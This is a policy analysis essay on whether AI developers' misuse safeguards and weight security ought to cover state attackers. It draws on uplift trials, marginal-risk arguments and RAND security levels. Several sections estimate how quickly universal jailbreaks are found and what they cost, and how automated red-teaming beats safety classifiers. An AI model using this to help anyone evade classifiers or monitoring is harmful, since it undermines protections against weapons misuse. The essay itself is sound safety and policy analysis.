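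OpenAI mentioned states as attackers too, though only in its method for choosing which parts of the weapons process to focus on. It called a step critical if an attacker could not do without it, AI could help a great deal with it, and it was common to several types of attacker, such as "nation states, terrorist organizations, and/or lone-wolf scenarios". Because of this last condition, a difficulty that only a state program faces would probably not count as critical. OpenAI also noted that more hostile relations between states could change its threat model.

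Like Anthropic, OpenAI assumed that an attacker would need the model repeatedly over weeks or months, so it focused its safeguards on preventing universal jailbreaks. But it drew a bolder conclusion, claiming that with the safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described" in its threat model. Since one of those pathways involves experts, this claim should cover a government scientist as well as a lone amateur.

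OpenAI had some good evidence for this, but hardly enough to support "cannot". It recruited 16 experienced red-teamers with relevant PhDs. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk, and OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided that its rules allowed the answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, some of them on earlier systems, and OpenAI patched them all. Determined professionals therefore kept finding ways through before the release, but this doesn't show that outsiders could do the same, because the institute could see information that ordinary attackers can't, such as the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.

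OpenAI also tested novices. After a trial run with experienced red-teamers, it hired people with science or engineering backgrounds outside biology to take one-hour quizzes about making two known biological agents. On one quiz, participants averaged about 51 percent with ChatGPT agent and 45 percent without it. On the other, they averaged 37 percent with it and 38 percent without it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit, and one-hour quizzes are weak evidence about the effect of help that continues for weeks.

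OpenAI does not report giving these novices a jailbreak that someone else had found, so its test was about novices working alone. Anthropic's small trial was about novices using another person's jailbreak.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind's decision, on 1 August 2025, was the most tentative of the three. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's alert threshold for CBRN weapons, an early warning set below the critical level. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says the company could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level and needed further study to decide.

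The feared attacker was the "low-resourced actor" in version 2.0 of Google's framework. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through scenarios for such an attacker. Google then asked them how much Deep Think would increase a motivated person's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the chance of success without the model, but estimated that it would help substantially more than web searches at some stages of an attack. Their judgement and the model's general abilities were the main reasons for Google's warning.

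Google reported no trial in which novices used the model, which was normal at the time. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reviewed seven companies in July and found that only Anthropic had reported one. OpenAI's quizzes appeared that month, but OpenAI ran them with the safeguards on, so they did not measure what the unprotected model could do.

Some of Google's outside testers found that Deep Think occasionally made mistakes that only an expert would notice. This matters for the choice of attacker because two low-resourced people might gain different amounts from the model. A student with no biology training might follow the bad advice, while the unemployed virologist in the earlier example could spot the mistake and use the rest.

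Because of the early warning, Google released the model with several layers of protection. It blocked dangerous answers, limited how much people could use the model, and monitored conversations for misuse, with specialists reviewing flagged conversations. It could close accounts for serious misuse, and red-teamers tested the protections. Google also prepared an internal safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before the launch.

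Google's security already matched RAND's SL2, the level Google's framework recommended, so the company announced no new protection against theft. Like the other two companies, it assumed that making a weapon would take a long time and many conversations, giving it more chances to detect the attempt through monitoring.

### From precaution to routine

The precautions soon became normal practice. In August, OpenAI treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as High in biology and used almost the same sentence about novices and definitive evidence. Anthropic has since become less hesitant. In the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, it treats the model as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones, and keeps the ASL-3 safeguards in place.

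In August 2026, OpenAI used the same "cannot rule out" wording about Astra's cyber abilities and compared the decision with its preparations for biological risk the year before. For biology, OpenAI had said which attackers it was worried about and had tested its safeguards with people chosen to resemble them. Its cyber threshold didn't specify a novice, expert or state attacker to represent in such a test.

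## How much would AI add to what novices, experts and states can already do?

The companies often defend their choice of which attackers to guard against by citing marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. For states, this argument has two versions, which use different baselines.

One way to judge how much a model adds is to compare it with older tools. A state weapons program already has scientists, laboratories and secret research, so a model might add little. In 2025, Anthropic gave this reason, subject to further testing, for excluding states that target the company from the attackers its security standard covers.

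The other version compares the model with rival models. A state that can build or download an equally good model loses little when OpenAI or Anthropic refuses to help.

These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a model would save a weapons program two years compared with the tools of 2021, but a free model from another developer would save it the same two years. The first model is very dangerous by the 2021 comparison, but it adds nothing to what the program could already do with the free model.

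Anthropic's 2025 policy used both. For its lower weapons threshold, Anthropic compared the model with the online resources of 2023, saying it wanted to know how much risk the current generations of models were creating. Fixing the date was wise, because a company that compares each model only with the previous one could fail to notice small increases in risk adding up to a disastrous one. But for jailbreaks, the policy's test was whether attackers could get information that helped them greatly "relative to other available tools", which presumably include rival models. A model could therefore cross the threshold because it was far better than the online resources of 2023, while a jailbreak of it mattered less because a competitor's model gave the same help.

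### Many novices or a few state programs

The harm a model adds through a group of attackers depends on roughly four numbers: how many attackers there are, how likely each is to attempt an attack in a given year, how much the model raises the chance of success, and how many people a successful attack kills. Multiplying them gives the expected number of extra deaths a year. All the figures in this table are invented.

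| Scenario | Attackers | Chance that each one tries in a year | Added chance of success | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups gain equally | 10 million novices | 1 in 1 million | 1 percentage point | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Both groups gain equally | 10 state programs | 1 in 1,000 | 1 percentage point | 1 million | 100 |
| States gain more | 10 million novices | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 percentage points | 10,000 | 100 |
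| States gain more | 10 state programs | 1 in 1,000 | 10 percentage points | 1 million | 1,000 |

Novices make about ten attempts a year, while state programs make one a century. When the model adds the same chance of success to each group's attempts, it adds one novice success every ten years. Novices then account for ten times as many extra deaths as states, even though each state attack is far worse. In the case where states gain more, they account for more extra deaths than novices, although the number of attempts and the harm per attack are the same.

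Anthropic's reason for excluding states concerns only that column. It is plausible for known weapons, because a program that would succeed 95 percent of the time without AI can gain at most five percentage points. A program trying to develop a new weapon will probably fail without help, so a model has much more room to improve its chances.

The table also assumes that the model does not make the weapon deadlier. Suppose each state attack has a 50 percent chance of success with or without the model, but the model raises the death toll of a successful attack from 1 million to 2 million. Expected deaths then rise by 5,000 a year, more than in any row of the table.

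However, deterrence makes a state attack less likely, because a government has a population to protect and may fear retaliation. If the chance of a state attack were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, every figure for states would be a hundred times smaller. Nobody can measure that chance well, so the evidence is mostly about how much a model helps.

### What novices gained in a real laboratory

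The largest public test of novices in a laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without their usual classifiers.

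Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, and 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

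The trial is fairly good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out a meaningful benefit. The researchers expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. For the core tasks alone, the researchers' estimate implies a completion rate of about 8.7 percent with AI, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, but the results are also consistent with anything from 4.6 to 15.5 percent with AI.

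That range includes very different values for the added chance of success in the table. The figures for a real weapon would presumably be lower, since participants in the trial worked in a stocked laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or set up equipment. Newer models might raise them.

The models often gave novices wrong genetic sequences and reagents for one of the tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching somebody do it. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, so they may gain more from the same model. The trial included no experts, so it could not test this.

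If that is right, the usual view that AI adds the most to what novices can do is partly wrong. Novices have the most to learn but may be the least able to learn it from a model, whereas a state program has people who can check the model's advice and technicians who can carry it out.

Even a large gain in novices' laboratory skill might not raise the overall risk in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That doubling would follow if a quarter of the original risk came from people whose chance of success rose fivefold and the rest of the risk stayed the same, though the forecasters may have reasoned differently.

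### Uplift at the computer

Novices gained far more in a study that required no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (margin of error 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have exaggerated the novices' advantage.

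The models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. This fits the idea that an unskilled user wastes some of the model's ability. It also suggests that skill may matter less as models do more of the work, since a novice who accepted the model's answer would often have scored better.

A review of this research, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work, and may depend on the user's expertise. It mentions two earlier studies, by OpenAI and RAND, that found no statistically significant benefit from AI in planning biological attacks. More recently, AI agents outperformed the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work.

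The gap between digital and physical uplift matters when comparing novices with states. Even a good design is of little use to Ana, the laboratory technician from the earlier example, if she can't make it at home, but a state program can give it to a team with a suitable laboratory. The studies don't measure this difference directly, because no published trial has given a model to a real state program and compared it with one that had none.

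### Does Anthropic's reason for excluding states still hold?

The closest public evidence about well-equipped attackers comes from Anthropic's tests for the threshold its system cards call CB-2, which concerns whether a model could replace scarce weapons experts.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such actors need not be states, but a state program is an obvious example. This assessment is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2025 reason for excluding states, because a state that steals the weights gets the model without safeguards.

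Anthropic was a little more cautious about the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. It thought the model would give limited uplift to people who otherwise could not develop such weapons, but was uncertain how it would affect weapons development by other threat actors. In September, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, and kept the same biological safeguards.

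Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's results from 16-hour exercises on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths, apparently safer stand-ins for weapons work. Graders estimated that the participants' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model.

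Still, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 overestimated how new its ideas were and relied on papers of little relevance. Anthropic concluded that the model is highly capable of supporting literature reviews and computational analysis, but poor at judging novelty and the importance of technical details.

These results support Anthropic's decision on CB-2, since a model with such poor judgement cannot replace a world-leading specialist. They give much weaker support for leaving states out. A major weapons program probably has senior scientists who can reject the model's bad ideas and use the rest. Such a program could benefit greatly from cutting three weeks of analysis to two days, even though the model replaces none of its scientists.

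Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, criticises the threshold on similar grounds, arguing that Anthropic's revised wording covers only the model's ability to substitute for scarce expertise, not other ways it could help. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold, but he asks what scores would have crossed it and doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

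MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the earlier Mythos 5.1 decision and found that it rested mostly on models' failures in red-teaming exercises with experts and non-experts. The models did not show good strategic judgement, produce expert-level ideas or give well-calibrated technical advice. Human exercises are probably the best available test of whether a model can replace an expert, but they are slow and small. Their results also depend on who takes part, because a team that is bad at using the model could make it look safer than it is.

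States also seem to think the models are useful. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biology. This makes it harder to assume that states have no use for a commercial model, though it does not show that the groups were building weapons or gained much.

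Judging by what Anthropic wrote in June, Mythos 5 probably would not have passed the 2025 policy's test for help to state programs, which also counted speeding up their existing work as help. The exclusion was reasonable for a model like Opus 4, if the limited testing behind it was accurate, but the stated reason for it no longer fits Anthropic's strongest models well.

The current policy does not depend on that reason, because it leaves security against better-resourced thieves to the industry recommendations. Any argument for not guarding the weights against states now needs another reason, such as what rivals do.

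Vetting users is not enough to solve this problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations can apply for approval to use Mythos, but a thief who copied the weights could use the model without it.

### When a rival's model already creates the risk

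Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems pose relatively less risk given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic can use this argument to justify going ahead even when it thinks AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry.

If it does so, its Risk Report has to cover four additional subjects:

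- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how this comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits come from keeping its models or building better ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee the company. But when marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

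This check is useful because it makes it harder for executives under commercial pressure to use the argument quietly. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's share of the total is small. But the policy doesn't define "a major role", so an executive might avoid the extra approvals by calling the comparison a minor factor. The policy also doesn't require Anthropic to be safer than the rival it points to.

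OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in the same area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer did. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to prove that they are.

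Whenever the Safety Advisory Group assesses safeguards under the same framework, it also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence about how rivals protect their models. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to this step, so the group could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival without formally lowering the requirement, although nothing public shows that it has done so.

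Neither company limits these provisions to particular attackers. They could use them to justify weaker protection against novices as well as states.

### What states can get elsewhere

A state has more alternatives to a company's AI model than most attackers do. The most advanced countries can train their own models, and others can download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published. A state can run such a model on its own computers, where no company can monitor its use, and train away its refusals. Blocking a state from using OpenAI's or Anthropic's models achieves little if it already has access to one that is as good.

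Reflection, another AI developer, has tried to measure directly how much risk its Beam model adds beyond that of an existing open-weight model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either Kimi K3 or an early version of Beam to plan how to reconstruct a virus, without knowing which model they had. An expert graded their plans on 14 points that a successful laboratory protocol should cover.

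Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 is a fair way to find out whether releasing Beam would give novices something new, but it can't show whether both models are dangerous. If Kimi K3 already helped novices a great deal, Beam could help them just as much and still add nothing. The trial was also too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. Reflection is running laboratory trials for more capable models. A similar comparison for states would need participants with much more expertise.

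Novices can also use open-weight models, which weakens the case for leaving out states on the grounds that they have access to such models. Novices may need a hosting service or a friend who understands computers, but plenty of people can run a downloaded model. Companies that guard their own products against novices evidently think this is worthwhile despite the alternatives. To justify treating states differently, they would have to show that states gain much more from those alternatives than novices do.

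They could make that case for a country with a strong AI industry, which may have its own model that novices cannot use. The case would not cover a small state with a weapons program but no major AI developer, because that state depends on the same open-weight models as everyone else.

The argument is weakest for the best model in the world. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind the leader. A state that steals the leading model's weights now gets its abilities six months earlier than it otherwise could. That may not matter for writing better reports, but it could matter a lot if the leading model is the first that can design a new weapon. The state could also use the stolen weights to improve its own models, an advantage that might last after open-weight models catch up. Once comparable models are freely available, the case for spending a lot to keep the older weights from states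 is much weaker.

### If every developer makes the same argument

Suppose five developers have equally capable models, none of them guarded against states, and together they add a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe. If only one developer guarded its model, the risk would not change, because the state would use one of the other four. Each developer therefore calculates that its marginal risk is zero, even though the five together create the entire 5 percent risk.

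Anthropic's reply is the one it gives for its industry recommendations: a careful developer cannot solve this by pausing on its own, and would lose its chance to do safety research if it did. This could be right about pausing but is less persuasive about security. A developer can protect its weights better and still release the model, though the extra security may slow it down.

Anthropic also promises "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the competitor has introduced a significantly better one and it could do the same at comparable or lower cost. The promise does not necessarily include a delay. One company's improvement could then spread to others. But this helps least with expensive measures that no competitor has adopted, which probably include many defences against states.

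OpenAI's three conditions offer some protection against a race to the bottom. A company cannot use the clause until a rival has released a dangerous model with weaker safeguards, so a group of companies with the same rule would have no reason to start lowering theirs. But if somebody outside the group publishes a model with almost no protection, each company could cut its safeguards to slightly above that level and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent large cuts, but each company would assess its own cut separately, and several small increases in risk can add up.

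A regulator could avoid this by judging the developers together. Anthropic thinks its industry recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Until then, much depends on the word "unavoidably" in Anthropic's definition of marginal risk. The risk from a model whose weights are already public is unavoidable, because nobody can recall the model, but the risk from a competitor leaving its weights unprotected against theft by states is not, especially if the competitor did so because Anthropic had.

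## Could a developer stop a state, and what would it cost?

A company that expects states to gain from its model might still leave them out of the actors its safeguards target, because it thinks that no available defence would work or that one would cost too much. New research can refute the first claim, but the second is harder to settle because it also depends on how much harm a state would do. Both claims have to be assessed separately for theft and misuse, since a thief who succeeds once keeps the model, while a user has to keep getting past the safeguards.

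### Can a company keep a state from stealing the weights?

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5, the level meant to stop the top operations of the most capable states, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It thought off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state. RAND listed only measures that would not require novel research, but companies would still have to develop many of them, and some could take years. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state operation.

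Anthropic quoted RAND's judgement in February 2026 to help explain version 3.0 of its policy. It said that three problems had combined:

- Its models had come close to the old thresholds, but tests could not show whether they had crossed them, so it had only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.
- American politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and federal action on AI safety was slow.
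- The safeguards that the old policy required at higher levels might be impossible without collective action.

Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

In the quotation, RAND called SL5 impossible but did not say the same of SL4, which is meant to stop most ordinary operations by state-backed groups. Anthropic now recommends SL4 to the industry without promising to meet it, and GovAI treats SL4 as equivalent to the ASL-4 security standard in Anthropic's old policy. So Anthropic used evidence about the most extreme attacks to explain why it would no longer promise protection against more ordinary ones. In Anthropic's defence, the old policy never fully defined ASL-4, and a state that made Anthropic's weights a top priority would be mounting the kind of attack that SL5 is meant to stop.

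Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, made a stronger argument in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state programs by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

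Protection might be possible if the company accepted a long delay, so the argument is mostly about whether the delay would be worthwhile. Karnofsky thinks it would be a mistake because some rivals would treat it as an opportunity and the evidence of danger is too ambiguous for a pause to persuade anyone else.

He also gave a reason that Anthropic's announcement left out. Since crossing a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models were below it. He doesn't think the company's judgments were unreasonable. But Anthropic's 2025 case for excluding states depended on a similar conclusion, that the model was well below the threshold for helping state weapons programs. That pressure is a reason to want more evidence for that conclusion than Anthropic had for Opus 4.

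### Newer plans against state thieves

A nonprofit task force is trying to make SL5 achievable. In March it published its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), with contributions from OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. This is more hopeful than RAND's judgement, but setting a target does not show that it is feasible.

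The draft would keep the weights in enclaves on a network with no outside connection. Each enclave would occupy a single site, and hardware would limit how fast data could leave it. Anything too large for that limit would have to travel on encrypted drives, which might make training one model across several sites infeasible. The chips would also need protections that current commercial chips lack and that take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that a sophisticated attacker has poisoned.

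These long lead times partly support Karnofsky, because a company that needs SL5 within two years probably can't reach it in time. But a company that waits until it needs SL5 will always find it infeasible, so the draft concentrates on work that has to start years in advance.

Anthropic has started some of this work in its "moonshot" security projects, according to *Previous goals*, its archive of completed and revised targets. In one project, the company set out to build a small imitation of its research environment under extreme security and see how much this reduced productivity. By May, after initial discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It moved the deadline for the first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that it could work on more ordinary improvements.

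In October, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built prototype environments, listed the controls it would need and begun introducing them. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. This is progress since May, but Anthropic had not focused on physical security to match, and a prototype does not show that the full system would withstand a state. The update also gives no figure for lost productivity, which would be the most useful number for judging the cost argument.

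The second project is a way to check that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. It would help against an attacker who secretly alters the model, but not against one who copies it.

Anthropic also wants to complete a strong majority of a list of wider security improvements by July 2027, but it does not say which attackers these should stop. Protection seems to be needed sooner, since Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had already met its threshold for AI research.

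### What would better security cost?

Anthropic could afford its current level of security. It said that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, and that new checks on code changes had not significantly slowed its engineers. In 2026 it described the overall cost of ASL-3 as reasonable.

RAND expected SL4 to require significantly more sacrifices in productivity and convenience than the levels below. Some of its experts said a company could not secure its weights without cutting the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND thought better software interfaces could ease the problem by letting researchers use a model without being able to copy it.

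The cost of isolating a model depends on what the model is for. A company can't sell access to a model that is cut off from the internet, and RAND wrote that supporting commercial products under SL5 would take more research. Thiergart and colleagues focus on a company that is close to automating AI research, because more of its models' value would then come from internal work than from customers. Isolating an unreleased research model would cost that company less revenue. But once the company released the model, a state could try to steal the copy that serves customers.

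Work on one security measure also takes effort away from others. Karnofsky worries that ASL-3 led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights and neglect many small, unglamorous improvements that would help against a wide range of attacks. This is a good reason to reconsider which controls come first, but a weaker reason to exclude states from the threat actors that safeguards target, because basic security measures help against them too. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-implemented security foundations are important.

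A control that cannot stop a state may still slow it down. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the company limits outbound traffic from the systems that hold them to ten megabits a second. Even a spy agency that had defeated every other control would need more than 18 days to copy the weights over the network, which would give the company a better chance of noticing than if the theft took an hour. The agency might find another way to get the weights out, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are useful and whether they interfere with legitimate work.

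### What would a jailbreak cost a state?

Anthropic makes the feasibility argument about misuse too. It wrote in February 2026 that it had always expected robust protection against misuse by state-level actors to be "difficult or impossible" for one company. It cited RAND to support its argument about theft but offered no comparable study for misuse.

Anthropic's top bounty of $26,000 gives a rough price for one jailbreak. That works out to $520 an hour if a jailbreak takes about 50 hours, as it did for winners of Anthropic's 2025 jailbreak challenge. RAND put the price of a single zero-day between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so a jailbreak would be near the cheap end of what state hackers already buy.

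The attacker may need more than one jailbreak. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 safeguards report that it could often fix a jailbreak in one to ten days. If Anthropic found and fixed each one after ten days, a three-month weapons project would need nine, at a total cost of $234,000.

Jailbreaks are also getting harder to find. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents this and other trends from tests since November 2023. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable, and protection varied between companies.

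The last column of this table shows what would happen if the effort rose 40-fold again, from 50 hours to 2,000. The budgets are RAND's for break-ins, so they are only a rough guide to what each attacker would spend on jailbreaks.

| Attacker | One jailbreak, 50 hours | Nine jailbreaks, 50 hours each | Nine jailbreaks, 2,000 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with ten free hours a week | 5 weeks | 45 weeks | About 35 years |
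| Criminal group with $1 million | 2.6% of budget | 23% of budget | More than nine times its budget |
| Ordinary state operation with $10 million | 0.3% of budget | 2.3% of budget | 94% of budget |
| Top-priority state operation with $1 billion | Less than 0.01% of budget | 0.02% of budget | 0.9% of budget |

At 2025 levels of effort, having to keep finding jailbreaks would stop most hobbyists and noticeably strain a criminal group's budget, but a state would hardly notice the cost. Another 40-fold improvement would make the project very expensive for an ordinary state operation, though not for a top-priority one. Cost alone will therefore probably never stop a state that cares enough, but it could stop many of the less important projects states might try.

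The estimates could be too low or too high. Most contestants in the challenge failed, so a buyer might have to pay several testers to get one jailbreak. But a state laboratory stuck on one step may not need a universal jailbreak. The UK institute's testers are perhaps a better stand-in for a state team than Anthropic's contestants. They needed only hours, though they tested different systems.

Automation could also make jailbreaks much easier to find. Anthropic tried its automated red-teaming system on eight questions from its bounty program, against three generations of its biological weapons classifier. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

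A state could presumably build a similar system, so the hours of human work an attack takes may soon matter less. But Anthropic can attack its own classifiers as often as it likes, while a state would have to attack them through accounts that Anthropic can monitor and close. Anthropic also has a chance to fix the flaws its system finds before anyone else discovers them.

### Are stronger classifiers too expensive?

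In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic argued that its policy did not require "extraordinarily restrictive measures" with costs out of proportion to their benefits. It added that such measures could take effort away from its other work on reducing risk. The principle is sensible, but Anthropic also wrote that nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic could measure a safeguard's cost, but because it could not measure the benefit, deciding whether the cost was disproportionate was largely a matter of judgement.

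The measurable drawbacks are extra computing and wrongful refusals, and both have fallen quickly. In Anthropic's first paper on these safeguards, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a version designed for practical deployment increased computing costs by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A company that spends $100 million a year running its models would pay almost $24 million more and refuse about 3,800 more of every million ordinary requests. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it described the extra computing only as "moderate".

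The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduces the extra compute by having a classifier that uses little compute screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. Anthropic reported that, with this and other changes, the system used one-fortieth as much compute as a single classifier that examines every exchange in full. Because that baseline differs from the 2025 system, the new overhead can't be calculated by dividing 23.7 percent by 40. The new system refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

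These improvements greatly weaken the argument that classifiers are too burdensome in general. They matter less for states, because average traffic contains few advanced biology questions. In 2025, Anthropic retrained a classifier to block newly discovered jailbreaks and tested it on sets of harmless questions. Wrongful refusals rose on some of these sets, including from 17.9 to 21.5 percent on a set of difficult biology questions. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless biology would largely solve this.

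A classifier designed to hinder a state laboratory would have to block narrower, more expert questions, many of which ordinary virologists also ask. Legitimate scientists would then bear most of the burden. Exempting vetted researchers would reduce that burden, but it would also give a state a reason to pose as a vetted researcher or recruit one.

Much of the cost of classifiers is staff time. Karnofsky describes work across many departments to fit them into Anthropic's products, deal with complaints and requests for exemptions, and make sure that partners who offer its models use them too. He is unsure whether the classifiers were worth the effort, even against the novices they were meant to stop. However, extending an existing system to cover better-resourced attackers should take less organisational work than building the first one.

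### No guarantee against anyone

Anthropic writes in its roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", because attackers keep adapting. This applies to novices as well as states, yet Anthropic still spends a lot of money and effort on stopping novices. The lack of a guarantee therefore doesn't by itself justify leaving states out.

Partial protection can also expose an attacker. A state that needs nine jailbreaks has to make many failed attempts, and each one gives the company a chance to notice a pattern. Anthropic wants to have a system by January 2027 that can investigate such patterns across many users with little or no human help, starting with possible cyberattacks. A careful state might avoid detection or switch to an open-weight model. But if the company's model is better than the open-weight ones, the state would still lose some help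 by switching.

A company could commit to a level of effort against state attackers without promising to stop them. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. Karnofsky is wary of rigid promises because they can tie a company to the wrong measures and encourage staff to follow the letter of a rule while missing its purpose. That is a good objection to a fixed list of controls written years in advance, but it applies much less to a minimum budget for defending against states, because the security team could still change its methods as it learned what worked.

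## Are state threats the government's job?

A company might also leave states out because it thinks dealing with hostile states is the government's job. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to make this argument outright in their current frameworks, either for deployment safeguards or for security against theft, but a reader could infer it from some of what they say.

Anthropic comes closest to treating state threats as the government's job. It plans to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying routes to novel weapons, which would give governments part of the work. But it still asks developers, in its industry recommendations, to withstand well-resourced attackers, so it has not concluded that developers can leave these attackers to others. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This concerns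 who can assess the danger, and it doesn't follow that the government should also be the one to stop a foreign weapons scientist from using ChatGPT.

Outside researchers have been more direct about the government's role, but they mostly ask it to help. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that companies "need not take on these challenges alone" and that the US government should assist with preparedness work that bears on national security. The Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that private companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentives to manage such risks. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, published in The Cipher Brief, warns that companies can't protect their unreleased models from theft on their own. None of these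 statements implies that a developer's duty ends once the attacker works for a state.

Put together from these pieces, the full argument would go roughly like this:

1. Treaties, sanctions and the threat of retaliation already deter states, but they hardly affect a lone terrorist.
2. Governments have the intelligence and the classified knowledge to recognise a foreign weapons program.
3. Companies have neither the mandate nor the means to oppose a foreign state.
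4. Developers should therefore guard against everyone else and leave states to governments.

Deterrence probably does more to stop a state from using a weapon than from developing one. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons program for years. Other governments can't punish what they don't know about. If a weapons program uses a commercial AI model, the best evidence may be in the AI developer's records.

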